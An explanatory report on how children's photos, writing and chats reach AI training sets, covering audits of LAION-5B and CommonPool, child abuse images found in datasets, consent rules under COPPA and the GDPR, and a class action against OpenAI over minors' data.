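# Training data from minors: what AI models learn from and about children

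## What is a minor's data, and how does training use it?

AI models learn to write, draw or transcribe speech from examples such as books, web pages, captioned photographs, recordings and, increasingly, people's conversations with chatbots. Some of these examples come from minors (people under 18), and others show or describe them. Developers gather billions of examples into a training set and rarely know the age of the person behind any one of them, so the share that involves minors is uncertain.

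Training on children's data raises privacy questions: who may permit the use of a child's words or picture, whether an outsider can extract them from a trained model, and whether the developer can remove them. It also affects what a model can do, since one trained on few examples of children's writing and speech may serve children badly. The law is mostly older than the technology. The US Congress passed its children's online privacy act in 1998, and Addae, Rogachova and colleagues (2026), in *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children*, observe that most of the main legal frameworks address traditional software rather than AI models. Privacy researchers have mostly worked with data from people of all ages, so their findings apply to children only by inference.

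### Three kinds of data

When a twelve-year-old writes an article about a river clean-up for her school newspaper and the school puts the issue on its website, the article is data that a child produced. So is a chatbot conversation in which she asks for help with fractions and mentions that her parents are separating.

Data about a child can exist without the child doing anything. If a father uploads a photo to a public album with the caption "Maya, 6, first day at Hillside Primary", the upload reveals Maya's face, first name, age and school. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025), a study of one very large collection of web images, distinguishes the data subject, the person the information is about, from the data uploader, the person who put it online. The subject may not know about the upload or have agreed to it.

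A storybook that an adult writes for six-year-olds is an example of what researchers call child-directed text. When an adult is talking to a child, the term is child-directed speech. Such a book normally contains no information about any real child, and the obvious person with a claim over its use is the author, who owns the copyright. A model can become good at bedtime stories by training on these books without seeing a sentence that a child wrote.

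Real material often fits more than one category. The river article names two classmates, so it is data by one child and about two others. A recording of a mother reading to her toddler contains both her child-directed speech and the toddler's interruptions. A researcher who reports training on "child language data" may mean the mother's speech, the toddler's or both.

The law also blurs these kinds of data. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, writes and enforces the rule that puts the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) into effect. The scope section of the *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2013), in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, refers to personal information "from and about children". The eCFR's *§ 312.2 Definitions* is narrower and defines collecting as gathering personal information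 from a child. When the Federal Trade Commission (2025) amended the rule, it added that an operator who learns a visitor's age from a source other than the child, such as a reliable outside platform, has not collected personal information under the rule. That remark was about age checks, but if it applied more widely, COPPA would not cover the father's upload at all, because nobody gathered the photo from Maya.

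The storybook's legal counterpart is a website "directed to children", which is defined by its intended audience, not by who wrote the content or whom it describes. But the FTC agreed with an industry commenter that material suitable for children does not by itself make a general site child-directed.

The EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) protects personal data, which Article 4 defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A name, a location or an online identifier is enough to identify someone, and so is a set of physical or social details that singles them out. It doesn't matter who created the information, so the photo is Maya's personal data although her father took it, and the classmates' names in the river article are the classmates' personal data. The storybook is nobody's personal data unless the author modelled a character on a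 recognisable child. The GDPR exempts an individual's purely personal or household activity, which may cover a parent who sends pictures to the grandparents. A company that gathers the same pictures for training cannot rely on that exemption.

### How a model learns from an example

A language model learns by guessing the next word. Take the river article. Software first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then gives the model an opening stretch, say "On Saturday our class picked up litter along the", and the model returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The word that really came next was "river". Training scores the guess with a number known as the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer:

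loss = −ln p(next token | tokens before it)

If the model gave "river" a probability of 2%, the loss is about 3.9. At 50% it would be about 0.7, and at 100% it would be zero. The model's behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights. For each weight, the software calculates whether a slight increase or a slight decrease would have lowered the loss, and it moves the weight a tiny step in the helpful direction:

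new weight = old weight − η × (rate at which the loss rises with that weight)

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The software then repeats the process for each token in the article and the rest of the corpus, in practice handling many passages at once. Whatever helps the model predict the next token ends up in the weights, without anyone telling it the rules of grammar or what a river is. If the corpus contains enough children's writing, this includes the spelling mistakes and turns of phrase typical of a given age.

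Many image generators learn by removing noise from pictures. During training, software adds random noise to Maya's photo, and the model estimates that noise from the noisy photo and its caption. The loss is the average squared difference between the estimated noise and the actual noise. After many repetitions with different pictures and amounts of noise, the model can generate a new picture from pure noise and a new caption. A speech recogniser trains on recordings paired with transcripts, and its loss falls as it gives more probability to the correct words. If few of the recorded voices belong to children, few of the adjustments to the model reflect how children sound.

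### What the weights hold

The finished model consists of the weights and a comparatively short program that runs them. The training set is not stored inside it as files and would be far too large to fit. A language model with 8 billion weights, at two bytes each, occupies 16 gigabytes. A training set of 15 trillion tokens, at roughly four bytes of text each, occupies about 60 terabytes, nearly four thousand times as much. Most of the training text survives only as a slight influence on weights that billions of other passages have also changed.

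This complicates removing a child's record. Addae and colleagues note that a conventional database keeps a user's data as a separate entry, whereas with a model the data may be spread across its parameters (weights) and by-products of processing such as caches. The school can delete the river article from its website, and a developer can delete it from the corpus, but neither deletion changes a model already trained on it.

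A model can reproduce parts of its training data. Each adjustment during training makes the exact wording of a passage slightly more probable, and if a passage recurs often enough, or is too unusual for general patterns to account for it, the model may become able to produce it word for word. This is called memorization, which means the model has stored a particular example closely enough to reproduce it, or for others to detect that it was in the training data. Researchers usually test for memorization by prompting a model with the start of a training passage and checking whether it produces the original continuation.

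Hong and colleagues review what such tests have recovered. Attackers extracted memorized text from ChatGPT, including personal details. Others entered captions from the training set into the image generators Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen and got pictures almost identical to the originals. Another group recovered training images without captions by giving Stable Diffusion some additional training. These tests covered training data in general, and none measured how often models reproduce children's text or pictures. They do show that data isn't necessarily private just because a model contains no files. Hong and colleagues also say that being in the training data doesn't guarantee a leak. A family photo that appeared once among billions of images is far less likely to be recovered than an image copied across hundreds of websites.

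### Pretraining, fine-tuning and users' chats

Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, usually runs on material that automated programs have copied, or scraped, from the web. The school newspaper, the father's album and an online copy of the storybook could all enter at this stage without anyone having chosen them. Hong and colleagues trace how images move from a website into an archive of the web, then into a table of links and captions, then into a downloaded dataset, and finally into a model. The dataset they study, DataComp CommonPool, contains 12.8 billion pairs of images and text and is so large that no one inspects each item.

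Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset chosen for a specific purpose. A company might fine-tune a speech recogniser on recordings of pupils reading aloud, or a tutoring chatbot on good explanations of fractions. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights in the same way as pretraining, so the model can memorize this data too. Unlike in pretraining, whoever selected the data could, at least in principle, have asked where it came from and how old the speakers or writers were.

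Chatbot companies can also use their users' conversations in either stage of training. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) analysed six leading developers' privacy policies and found that all six were training on consumers' chats by default by September 2025, after Anthropic switched from opt-in to opt-out. Two of the developers' policies did not specify any way to opt out. Business customers' chats were often excluded by default. OpenAI, for example, does not train on organisations' data unless they choose to share it.

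AI companies differed in how they treated teenagers' chats. Google said that it would train on the conversations of users aged 13 to 18 only if they opted in, and in May 2025 it opened its Gemini chatbot to children under 13. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI accepted users from the age of 13 but did not explain how they treated teenagers' chats. The analysis infers from this that they probably trained on the chats by default, which is reasonable, though the policies don't confirm it. These conversations raise different privacy concerns from scraped web pages, because a child like the girl with the fractions homework is typing into what looks like a private exchange rather than publishing something. Addae and colleagues also warn that a chatbot with a friendly, trustworthy manner can lead children to disclose more than they otherwise would.

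### The ages that matter

The law sets no single age at which a person's data stops being a child's. The US children's privacy rule defines a child as anyone under 13. A commercial service that is directed to children, or knows it is collecting data from them, must first get a parent's verifiable consent. The FTC's amendments to the rule took effect in June 2025, and companies had until April 22, 2026 to comply with most of them. In June 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to strengthen privacy protection for children and teenagers, but key senators had already opposed it, according to Law360's *House Sends Kids Online Safety Bill To Skeptical Senate*.

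In the EU, Article 8 of the GDPR sets the age at which children can consent to the use of their personal data. It applies when an online service is offered directly to a child and the company relies on consent as its legal ground. The default age is 16, and a parent must give or authorise consent for younger children. Member states may set a lower age, but not below 13. Austria chose 14, and Germany kept 16. In Britain, the *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026* lets ministers choose any age from 13 to 16 and set different ages for different services. Canada's federal privacy law sets no fixed age, and consent depends on the individual child's maturity.

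In September 2026, the European Commission proposed an EU KIDS Act that would stop children under 15 from opening their own accounts on social networks and video platforms. *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* (Dreyer, 2026) explains that the draft does not change Article 8 of the GDPR. A fifteen-year-old in Germany could therefore open an account but would still need a parent's consent to the data processing behind it.

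The threshold of 18 is the oldest of these and the most general. The United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child*, which dates from 1989, counts everyone under 18 as a child unless the law that applies to them sets a lower age of majority. Eighteen is also the usual age at which a person can make a fully binding contract. This matters because the terms of service that mention training are contracts, and the GDPR expressly leaves national contract law on children unchanged. A fifteen-year-old's chatbot conversation is therefore a child's data under the UN definition in the United States, Germany and Austria, but COPPA does not cover it in the United States. If the company relies on consent, it needs a parent's consent in Germany but not in Austria.

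### Why children are a special case

Adults' data also ends up in training sets without their consent, but other people create much of the record of a child. Parents, schools and sports clubs post names and pictures of children who are too young to object, or to know that there is anything to object to. Under consent law, the parent then acts as the child's representative, and in Maya's case the parent uploaded the photo.

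Children are also poorly placed to consent for themselves. A recital to the GDPR, an explanatory paragraph that precedes its articles, justifies specific protection for children on the ground that they may be less aware of the risks, the consequences and their rights. Parental consent is an imperfect substitute because, according to Addae and colleagues, parents often lack the information to understand how companies use their children's data. The same recital exempts counselling and preventive services from parental consent, since a child may need help without a parent's knowledge.

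The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, warned in *Data Protection Day 2026*, a January notice, that the risks can follow children throughout their lives and that their digital footprints are difficult to erase. CommonPool's curators, for example, drew on snapshots of the web from 2014 to 2022, before many site owners began telling AI scrapers to stay away. A girl who was three when a crawler found her picture in 2014 turned fifteen in 2026, still too young to consent for herself in Germany. She would have to find out that the picture was in the dataset before she could have it removed.

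## How does children's data reach training sets, and how much has been found?

Maya's first-day-of-school photo would pass through several organisations between her father's album and a model, without anyone having to seek out a picture of her. Hong and colleagues describe how the curators of DataComp CommonPool built their collection. LAION-5B, its best-known predecessor, was built in much the same way.

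### From the family album to the model

The upload gives the photo a web address. The father's caption may also become the picture's alt text, a written description for people who cannot see the image. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the web, may eventually send a program called a crawler to save the album page, including the photo's address and alt text, in a snapshot that anyone can download. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers should leave alone, but the company that runs the album writes that file, and the father has no say in it.

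CommonPool's curators extracted image addresses and alt text from years of these snapshots, then downloaded 16.8 billion images from those addresses. Software discarded images and alt text that it classed as sexual or toxic, and marked the position of each face it detected. After the curators also removed images that overlapped with standard test sets, 12.8 billion pairs of images and alt text remained.

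The curators released a table, not the pictures themselves. Each row holds an image's address, its caption and details such as its size and the positions of faces. Before training, a developer runs a script that visits every address and downloads whatever is still there, so each developer makes a new copy of Maya's photo from the album. The script blurs the faces marked in the table unless the user turns blurring off. Hong and colleagues estimate that at least 100 million faces in the full set are unmarked, so the script misses them. By the time of their study, people had downloaded the DataComp collections 2.2 million times.

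The father can delete the photo at any point, but deletion achieves less at each step.

| When the father deletes the photo | What changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Before the crawl | The photo never enters the archive from this page | Copies on other sites |
| After the crawl, before the curators fetch the picture | The fetch fails and the curators drop the row | The address and caption in Common Crawl's snapshot |
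| After the curators publish the table | New users of the table get an error | The row itself, and every copy that earlier users downloaded |
| After a developer downloads the picture | Nothing for that developer | The developer's copy |
| After training | Nothing | Whatever the weights hold |

When Hong and colleagues ran the script in April 2025, 21.4% of the picture addresses in their sample failed, although all of them had worked when the curators built the set two years earlier. Dead links accounted for 35.4% of the failures. In another 19.0%, the server refused permission, often because it had apparently recognised the script as a crawler. Every caption stayed in the table. If Maya's father had deleted the photo in 2024, a person reading the table in 2025 could still have learned her first name, her age and the name of her school.

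Deletion also fails when another site has copied the picture. Hong and colleagues traced an image of a military document showing a person's social security number to a social media account in that person's name, and found that CommonPool contained a copy from a different hosting site. That case presumably involved an adult, but a child's photo can spread the same way.

Some developers can get training data without a public crawl. Addae and colleagues report that Meta trained its generative models on public images and posts, including photos of children from adults' accounts. Companies also license or buy data and train on their users' chats.

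### The photos in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a table of 5.85 billion image links and captions that LAION, a German nonprofit, assembled from Common Crawl snapshots. Developers used parts of it to train the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. Deepfakes led Hye Jung Han, who researches children's rights and technology at Human Rights Watch, to the dataset. At least 85 Brazilian girls had reported that classmates used AI to make sexual images of them from their social media photos. Han told Roytburg (2024), in *AI models illegally training on real children*, that the realism of such images made her ask what the models had been trained on.

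Just Security's *Children's Personal Photos Are Powering AI Exploitation* describes an early search in which researchers reviewed 600 images from LAION-5B and found 41 personal photos of children. Human Rights Watch then published two national searches in mid-2024. In Brazil, it found 170 photos of children from at least ten states. Its *Australia* report covers 190 photos, with examples from every state and territory. Both searches examined less than 0.0001% of the dataset, or fewer than about 5,850 images.

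These numbers do not give a rate for the whole dataset, because the Just Security article does not explain how the researchers chose the 600 images. If the images were a random sample, 41 hits would imply about 400 million photos of children in LAION-5B, but a search aimed at children's photos would find them far more often than chance. The searches do show that such photos are in the dataset and how much information comes with them.

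That information was often enough to find the child. One Brazilian photo shows a two-year-old with her newborn sister, and its caption and embedded data reveal both girls' names and the hospital in Santa Catarina where the baby was born. An Australian photo of two boys, aged three and four, came with their full names, their ages and the name of their preschool in Perth. Human Rights Watch could find nothing about them elsewhere online. The web address of an American baby's photo contained her name, and the file recorded the precise location of her grandparents' house in rural Tennessee. Even if a family leaves the caption blank, the photo may reveal where and when it was taken, because phones and cameras can write both into the image file.

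Parents, grandparents and children had posted many of the photos on blogs and sharing sites, some a decade or more before LAION-5B existed. According to Han, the oldest dated from 1994. Schools had uploaded others, as had photographers hired by families. Many had few viewers and did not appear in online searches.

A few images came from posts that someone had tried to keep private. One, of two boys pulling faces, was a still from a YouTube video of teenagers celebrating the end of their exams. The person who posted the video had set it to "unlisted", which kept it out of YouTube's search results but let anyone with the address watch it. A crawler could probably reach the still if somebody had put that address on a public page, though Human Rights Watch did not establish how the image got into the dataset. YouTube's terms prohibit most scraping of faces, and the company did not respond to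 Human Rights Watch's request for comment.

### Who should remove them?

LAION confirmed that the photos were in the dataset and pledged to remove them. It disputed that models trained on LAION-5B could reproduce personal data verbatim. It also argued that children and their guardians were responsible for taking personal photos off the internet, and that doing so was the most effective protection. In its reply about the Australian photos, it urged Human Rights Watch to contact the families and "encourage removing the content from public domains".

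LAION has a point about the mechanics, since removing a row from one dataset leaves the photo online for the next crawler, while deleting the original breaks the link in every dataset that lists it. But parents can only delete photos they know about and control. They don't control a school's website or a photographer's portfolio, and they can't recall copies developers have already downloaded. They also have little reason to suspect that their child's picture is in a training set if it doesn't appear in any search.

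Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta, had told the Associated Press that LAION was responsible for filtering what it takes from the archive. Han asked LAION to keep children's data out of future collections and to remove it regularly from the existing one, but she told Roytburg that LAION had committed to neither.

In August 2024 LAION published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, and Human Rights Watch confirmed that the photos it had reported, which showed 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children, were gone. LAION (2024) counts 399 links, 41 from one report and 358 from another. These figures match the early search and the Brazilian children, so the count may leave out the Australian photos. LAION judged that only some of the links contained private information, but removed every match as a precaution. Human Rights Watch counted children whose faces and bodies were visible, while LAION may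 not have considered a face private without a name beside it.

The removal affects people who download the new table but not models already trained on the old one. Human Rights Watch adds that it could do this research only because LAION publishes its data, and that outsiders cannot search companies' private training sets.

### The CommonPool audit

Hong and colleagues downloaded CommonPool's official small version, a random sample of 12.8 million of its 12.8 billion rows (0.1%). Because the sample is random, it allows an estimate for the whole set, unlike the Human Rights Watch searches.

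The team searched the captions for "child" and related words and inspected the results by hand. They found children's passports and birth certificates, and a photo of a child lying unconscious in a hospital bed with the child's full name and medical condition in the caption. Many of these pictures came from news articles and blogs. The parents may well have agreed to the article, but that agreement would hardly have covered model training years later. Some CVs in the sample also included the dates of birth of the applicant's children.

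The team also looked for websites aimed at children, using the categories that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, assigns to sites. In a random selection of 100,000 of CommonPool's web domains, Cloudflare labeled 493 sites "Safe for Kids", and these accounted for 12,698 samples. The label was a poor guide to children's data, because just over a third of the samples came from a forum for radio-controlled models, and inspection found mostly toys and cartoons.

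Hong and colleagues ran a narrower search using the safe harbor programmes under COPPA, the US children's privacy law. In these programmes, an industry body certifies that its members follow the law's requirements. The researchers took the public membership lists of three such bodies, iKeepSafe, kidSAFE and PRIVO, and found 315 samples from 52 member sites. They examined all 315, of which 14 showed a child's face, 20 showed an adult's face and 14 contained a name.

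The subset is a thousandth of CommonPool, so 315 samples suggest about 315,000 in the whole dataset. Hong and colleagues give a range of 272,000 to 358,000, allowing for sampling error. That range includes every sample from the certified sites, even logos and product pictures, so it is not an estimate of children's records. Scaling up the 14 children's faces in the same way gives a rough figure of 14,000 across those sites, but with so small a count, the true number could plausibly be between 8,000 and 23,000.

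Even when an image was confirmed to show a child, Hong and colleagues could not determine whether it had come from the child, so it is unclear whether COPPA applies. They argue that a scraper cannot tell either.

### Why the true numbers are higher

The confirmed cases are minimums, partly because people have looked at so little of the data. Human Rights Watch reviewed at most a few thousand of the 5.85 billion images. The CommonPool team covered 12.8 million samples, which were too many to inspect one by one, so they used searches to choose which ones a person would review.

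Those searches miss a lot. A keyword search finds a child only if the caption contains the right word, and the analysis of captions concentrated on English. Maya's caption does not include the word "child", so a search for that word would miss it. The three membership lists do not cover every certified site, and most places where families post pictures, such as photo albums and personal blogs, have no reason to seek certification as children's services. In 2025 the auditors also could not retrieve the pictures at the 21.4% of addresses that failed, although people who used the table earlier may have copies.

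A count is a minimum only if a person has checked the cases in it. Software that flags possible personal data misses some of it and wrongly flags other material, and Hong and colleagues found that many of its detections were false. An unchecked count can be far too high, as Amazon discovered when it scanned its training data for images of child abuse.

### Illegal images in training sets

In December 2023, David Thiel, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that LAION-5B included links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). He identified 3,226 suspected instances, and outside experts validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media. The Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports that the images came from a wide range of sites, including mainstream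 social media.

The main tool for such work is hashing, which turns a file into a short code that identifies it. Child protection organisations keep lists of codes for known abuse images, and a dataset's owner can check its files against them without anyone viewing a picture. An exact hash changes completely if someone resizes or re-saves the image. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, still matches after small alterations, but it can also match an innocent picture that looks similar.

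LAION withdrew the dataset at once. LAION (2023) pointed out that its datasets offer only links and that it had applied its own filters. For the 2024 re-release, it compared its records with more than 16 million hashes, mostly from the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and removed 2,236 links, including Thiel's 1,008. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, since many of the links were probably dead. That bound covers only images LAION could match, because its method could not find images that no organisation had catalogued, and its exact hashes would also miss altered copies. LAION concluded that automated filters alone were not reliable enough.

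Models built on the old version stayed in circulation. Thiel praised LAION's clean-up but called for "tainted models" to be withdrawn, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. An older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion, which Stanford had identified as the most popular model for generating explicit images, remained easily available until Runway ML removed it that week.

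*Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, published by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection in October 2025, reports on a check of NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to train nudity detectors. The centre found nearly 680 images that it knew or suspected to be abusive or otherwise harmful material involving minors. More than 120 of them showed victims it had already identified or knew of. The centre did not search for abuse images that were new to it. NudeNet had been available for download since June 2019, and the centre found more than 250 academic works that cited the dataset, used it, or used a classifier trained on it.

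The largest number reported in the news came from Amazon, and most of it was wrong. US companies report suspected abuse images to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). *Amazon found 'high volume' of child sex abuse material* (2026), a January Bloomberg story carried by The Star, reports that Amazon accounted for most of the more than one million AI-related reports NCMEC received in 2025. Amazon found the material by scanning data for its models, and said it had deliberately set the matching threshold low. NCMEC complained that the reports did not include where the images came from, so investigators could do nothing with them.

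In April Amazon (2026) told Charles Grassley, chairman of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, that a human review of 1,098,047 flagged items had confirmed 4,376 as abuse images and found that 99.60% were false positives. Amazon withdrew the false reports and passed on the web addresses of the confirmed images where it had them. It had scanned billions of public items, and it says that it removed all flagged items before training. The case is therefore evidence of what the public web contains and what a developer who does not scan would be likely to take in, but it does not show that Amazon's models learned from these images.

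None of Amazon's reports concerned generated images, but for months newspapers and politicians took them as proof of a flood of AI-generated abuse images. Pfefferkorn points out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that NCMEC's form had a single "Generative AI" checkbox for everything from training data to AI-made pictures.

Other developers have found such material too. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they had scanned their training data and reported suspected images to NCMEC. Anthropic said that it scans and has had none to report, while Meta scans but would not say whether it had found any. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists more than 12,000 reports in 2025, apart from Amazon's, in which companies said they had identified abuse material in training data. That is hard to reconcile with NCMEC officials' description of the other companies' reports, in January, as a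 handful. The published total may include false matches, as Amazon's did. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* still lists more than 1.1 million reports from Amazon and does not mention the withdrawal.

In September 2026 plaintiffs in a lawsuit accused Elon Musk's company xAI of training its chatbot Grok on child abuse images, according to Tech Times UK's *Grok Allegedly Trained on Child Abuse Images* (2026). Unlike the findings on LAION-5B and NudeNet, the allegation does not rest on an outside audit of the dataset.

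### Children's writing

The figures for LAION-5B and CommonPool cover images and their captions. They can't be used to estimate how many articles, stories and forum posts by children are in language models' training data, even though much of that data comes from the same Common Crawl archive.

Text reaches training sets more directly than images do. An image dataset stores the address of each picture, and the developer must download the picture from the website, whereas a Common Crawl snapshot contains the words of the page. If the school deletes its newspaper's article about the river clean-up after the crawler has saved it, the article will not appear in later snapshots, but developers can still train on the saved copy.

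Text is also harder to audit for children's data. Hong and colleagues used software to search CommonPool's captions, and it flagged possible names in 1.3 million of the 12.8 million samples and possible addresses in 370,000. Many of the detections were false, and the software does not sort names by age. They also cite an earlier audit in which Dodge and colleagues used keywords and web addresses to examine text from Common Crawl. That method could count documents from school websites or from the certified services on the safe harbor lists. It would work badly for fan fiction sites and general forums, where a fourteen-year-old's story may appear next to an adult's, both under pen names.

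## Who can consent to training on a child's data?

When Maya's father uploaded the photo of her first day at school, he agreed to the album company's terms. No developer asked his permission to train an image generator on the photo. Even if one had, his answer might not have settled the matter, because the face is Maya's and she may disagree with him when she is eighteen.

Consent means permission from the person the data is about, or from someone entitled to act for that person. Several people might consent to the use of a child's data, but none of them is in a good position to do so.

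### Whose permission?

The law mostly relies on parents to consent. But a father who shares a photo of his daughter with relatives means it for them. He can't foresee what a developer will do with it ten years later, and his interests don't fully match hers. *Children's Digital Privacy and the Case Against Parental Consent*, an article in the Texas Law Review, argues that parental consent is a poor way to protect children's privacy, both as legal doctrine and as policy, and that the common law has traditionally disfavoured it.

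A child can also agree for herself. The girl with the fractions homework can accept a chatbot's terms in a second. If the terms require a parent's permission, she can click past that requirement too, and the company learns nothing about what her parents think.

Schools often consent on behalf of whole classes. A pupil can hardly refuse to use the platform her teacher sets homework on, and her parents may never see the contract. MLex's *Google can't rely on schools to get consent to collect student data* (2025) describes a lawsuit in which parents of US public-school pupils argue that Google never obtained meaningful consent from them. They also argue that Google uses laws meant to strengthen children's privacy to bypass it.

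Photos and chats can also include data about bystanders. Suppose a classmate stands next to Maya in the photo. His parents did not take it, post it or agree to anything, and Maya's father has no authority to agree for them. Similarly, a girl who asks a chatbot how to help a friend with an eating disorder gives the company health information about the friend.

Finally, a parent's decision about a six-year-old's photo may outlast the parent's authority over her. When she grows up, she can usually withdraw consent for future use, but a model may already have trained on the photo.

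### The amended US rule

The amended children's privacy rule in the United States deals mainly with the parent's decision. For children under 13, it requires verifiable consent through a method reasonably designed to ensure that the person agreeing is the parent. The approved methods now include multiple-choice questions that a twelve-year-old in the household could not answer, and matching the parent's face to an identity document. A company can also ask for a payment card without charging it. One certification body told the Federal Trade Commission that at most 11% of parents use the card method when a service offers it with a refundable charge. The agency expects more parents to accept if there is no charge.

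The older rule already let parents agree to collection and use without agreeing to disclosure to third parties. The amended rule requires separate consent for disclosure, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. Passing a player's details to a game's publisher so the game can load would be integral. Several commenters asked about AI training. In the commentary published with the rule, the agency replied that disclosures of a child's information to third parties "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies, are not integral" and "would require consent".

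The sentence concerns disclosure to third parties, and it appears in the agency's explanation of the rule, not in the rule's text. People often overstate it as a claim that the rule requires consent for AI training.

Suppose a reading app records eight-year-olds reading aloud. If its owner sends the recordings to another company to train that company's speech recogniser, parents must consent to this separately, and the app can't exclude a child because her parents refuse. If the owner trains its own recogniser, it doesn't disclose the recordings, so the parents' general consent to collection and use covers the training, provided the notice describes it. Parents who want the reading practice but not the training then have no separate consent to withhold.

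The rule gives her some protection, since a company can't require a child to provide more personal information than an activity reasonably needs. But the app already needs the recordings for reading practice, so training on them requires no extra collection. She can ask the company to delete her child's information and stop using it, though she would first have to know about the training.

The definitions narrow the consent requirement further. Disclosure means release "in identifiable form", so recordings that no longer identify a child may fall outside it. A contractor that supports the service's internal operations is not a third party. It is less clear how far that exception would let a contractor improve its own models, and the sentence about AI does not settle this.

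The limits on storage may matter more to a company that trains its own models. FTC rules now bar companies from keeping children's information indefinitely, and a company may keep it only as long as the purpose of collection reasonably requires. An exception lets a service take a child's voice command without parental consent, but the service must delete the audio as soon as it has responded, so it can't save the recordings for training.

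According to Data Protection Report (2025), a law firm's blog, the agency did not explain whether the consent requirement for AI covers data that companies collected before the amendments took effect. It also did not explain what a company must do if a parent withdraws consent after training, or how the duty to delete applies to training data. These gaps could be expensive for companies, since each breach of the rule carried a fine of up to $53,088 in 2025.

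The amendments also leave the school's role unsettled. The agency had proposed adding an exception to the rule that would let schools authorise data collection in place of parents, but dropped it for the time being because the Department of Education planned to change its own rules on pupils' records. Older guidance still applies, and it lets a school consent for parents only when the company uses the data for the school's benefit and for no other commercial purpose. A supplier that used pupils' essays to improve a product it sells elsewhere would struggle to meet that condition.

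### What the rule leaves out

Federal protection ends at 13, though some states protect older minors. According to Keller and Heckman's *Kids and teens privacy 2025 look back and 2026 predictions* (2026), Maryland's law has protected everyone under 18 since October 2024, and from January 2027 Vermont will require covered businesses to set minors' privacy settings to the highest level by default. But Keller and Heckman's *State kids privacy laws proliferate despite legal challenges* reports that opponents have often defeated such laws in court on free speech grounds.

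The federal rule also does not cover data like Maya's photo, which no company collected from her. It does not apply to a general-audience service that does not know a user is under 13. If a twelve-year-old tells a chatbot company that she is thirteen, her conversations normally count as a teenager's.

For teenagers' chats, then, the companies' own policies matter more than the federal rule. King and colleagues' Stanford analysis of six developers' policies described approaches besides Google's opt-in for teenagers. Microsoft said it collected data from users under 18 but did not use it to train its language models. Anthropic did not allow under-18s to have accounts, but it did not verify ages, so a fifteen-year-old who lied about their age would have had an adult's default settings.

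The parental controls OpenAI introduced in September 2025 let a parent stop the company from training on a teenager's conversations. The parent had to link the accounts and turn training off, which supports the inference in the Stanford analysis that training was on by default. In August 2026 the company released ChatGPT for Teens, with age-specific protections, parental controls and break reminders.

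With an opt-out of this kind, a teenager or parent has to know that training happens, find the setting and care enough to change it. A company that asks first may get less data, but it can at least show that somebody made a choice.

### Doe v. OpenAI Foundation

On October 13, 2026, a mother in Hawaii sued OpenAI on behalf of her two children in federal court in the Northern District of California (case 3:26-cv-11781), seeking to represent a nationwide class. This account relies on press reports of the complaint, chiefly Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

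Maxwell (2026) reports in *Hawaii Mother Sues OpenAI Over Children's Data* that the 12-year-old daughter allegedly began by asking ChatGPT about dinner and homework. Later she shared selfies because she was worried about acne, and asked what a normal weight was for her age. Her 16-year-old brother used the chatbot for schoolwork and relationship advice. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT's memory, personalised replies and follow-up questions drew such details out of children, and that OpenAI used the data to train its models. OpenAI's terms require a parent's permission for users under 18 and exclude children under 13. The plaintiffs say that OpenAI never contacts the parents and that a child need only give a name, claim to be at least 13 and click "Continue".

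The plaintiffs rely on contract law instead of the children's privacy act, which does not protect the sixteen-year-old and does not let private individuals sue. California Civil Code section 1568.5 provides that a minor's claim to have a parent's consent "shall not be considered to be consent". California Family Code section 6701 bars minors from delegating a power, and from making contracts about personal property that is not in their immediate possession or control. The plaintiffs argue that contracts that break this second rule are void from the start, so OpenAI's terms are void, including the clause that sends disputes to private arbitration.

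The proposed class is everyone in the United States who clicked "Continue" while under 18 and then gave ChatGPT at least one token of data, from November 2022 onwards, including children who lied about their age. The plaintiffs want the court to declare OpenAI's method of getting parental consent ineffective. They also seek restitution, punitive damages and a share of OpenAI's equity or its cash value, in proportion to the tokens each child contributed. They compare OpenAI to a thief who makes wine from stolen grapes and owes the victim the value of the wine.

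OpenAI had not answered in court when Bot Mutiny reported on the case. Maxwell quotes a company spokesman who disputes the allegations, but the reply appears to address lawsuits that eight states filed the next day. A separate case gives a better idea of OpenAI's likely defence. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that the company argued in August that another user's claims must fail "because she consented to OpenAI's terms of use and privacy policy". The Hawaii plaintiffs are trying to remove that defence where the user is a child.

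The plaintiffs' strongest point is that no parent takes part in the sign-up. OpenAI's own terms require a parent's permission, but if the plaintiffs are right about the sign-up page, the company has only the child's word that a parent gave it. Under Section 1568.5, the child's word does not seem to be enough.

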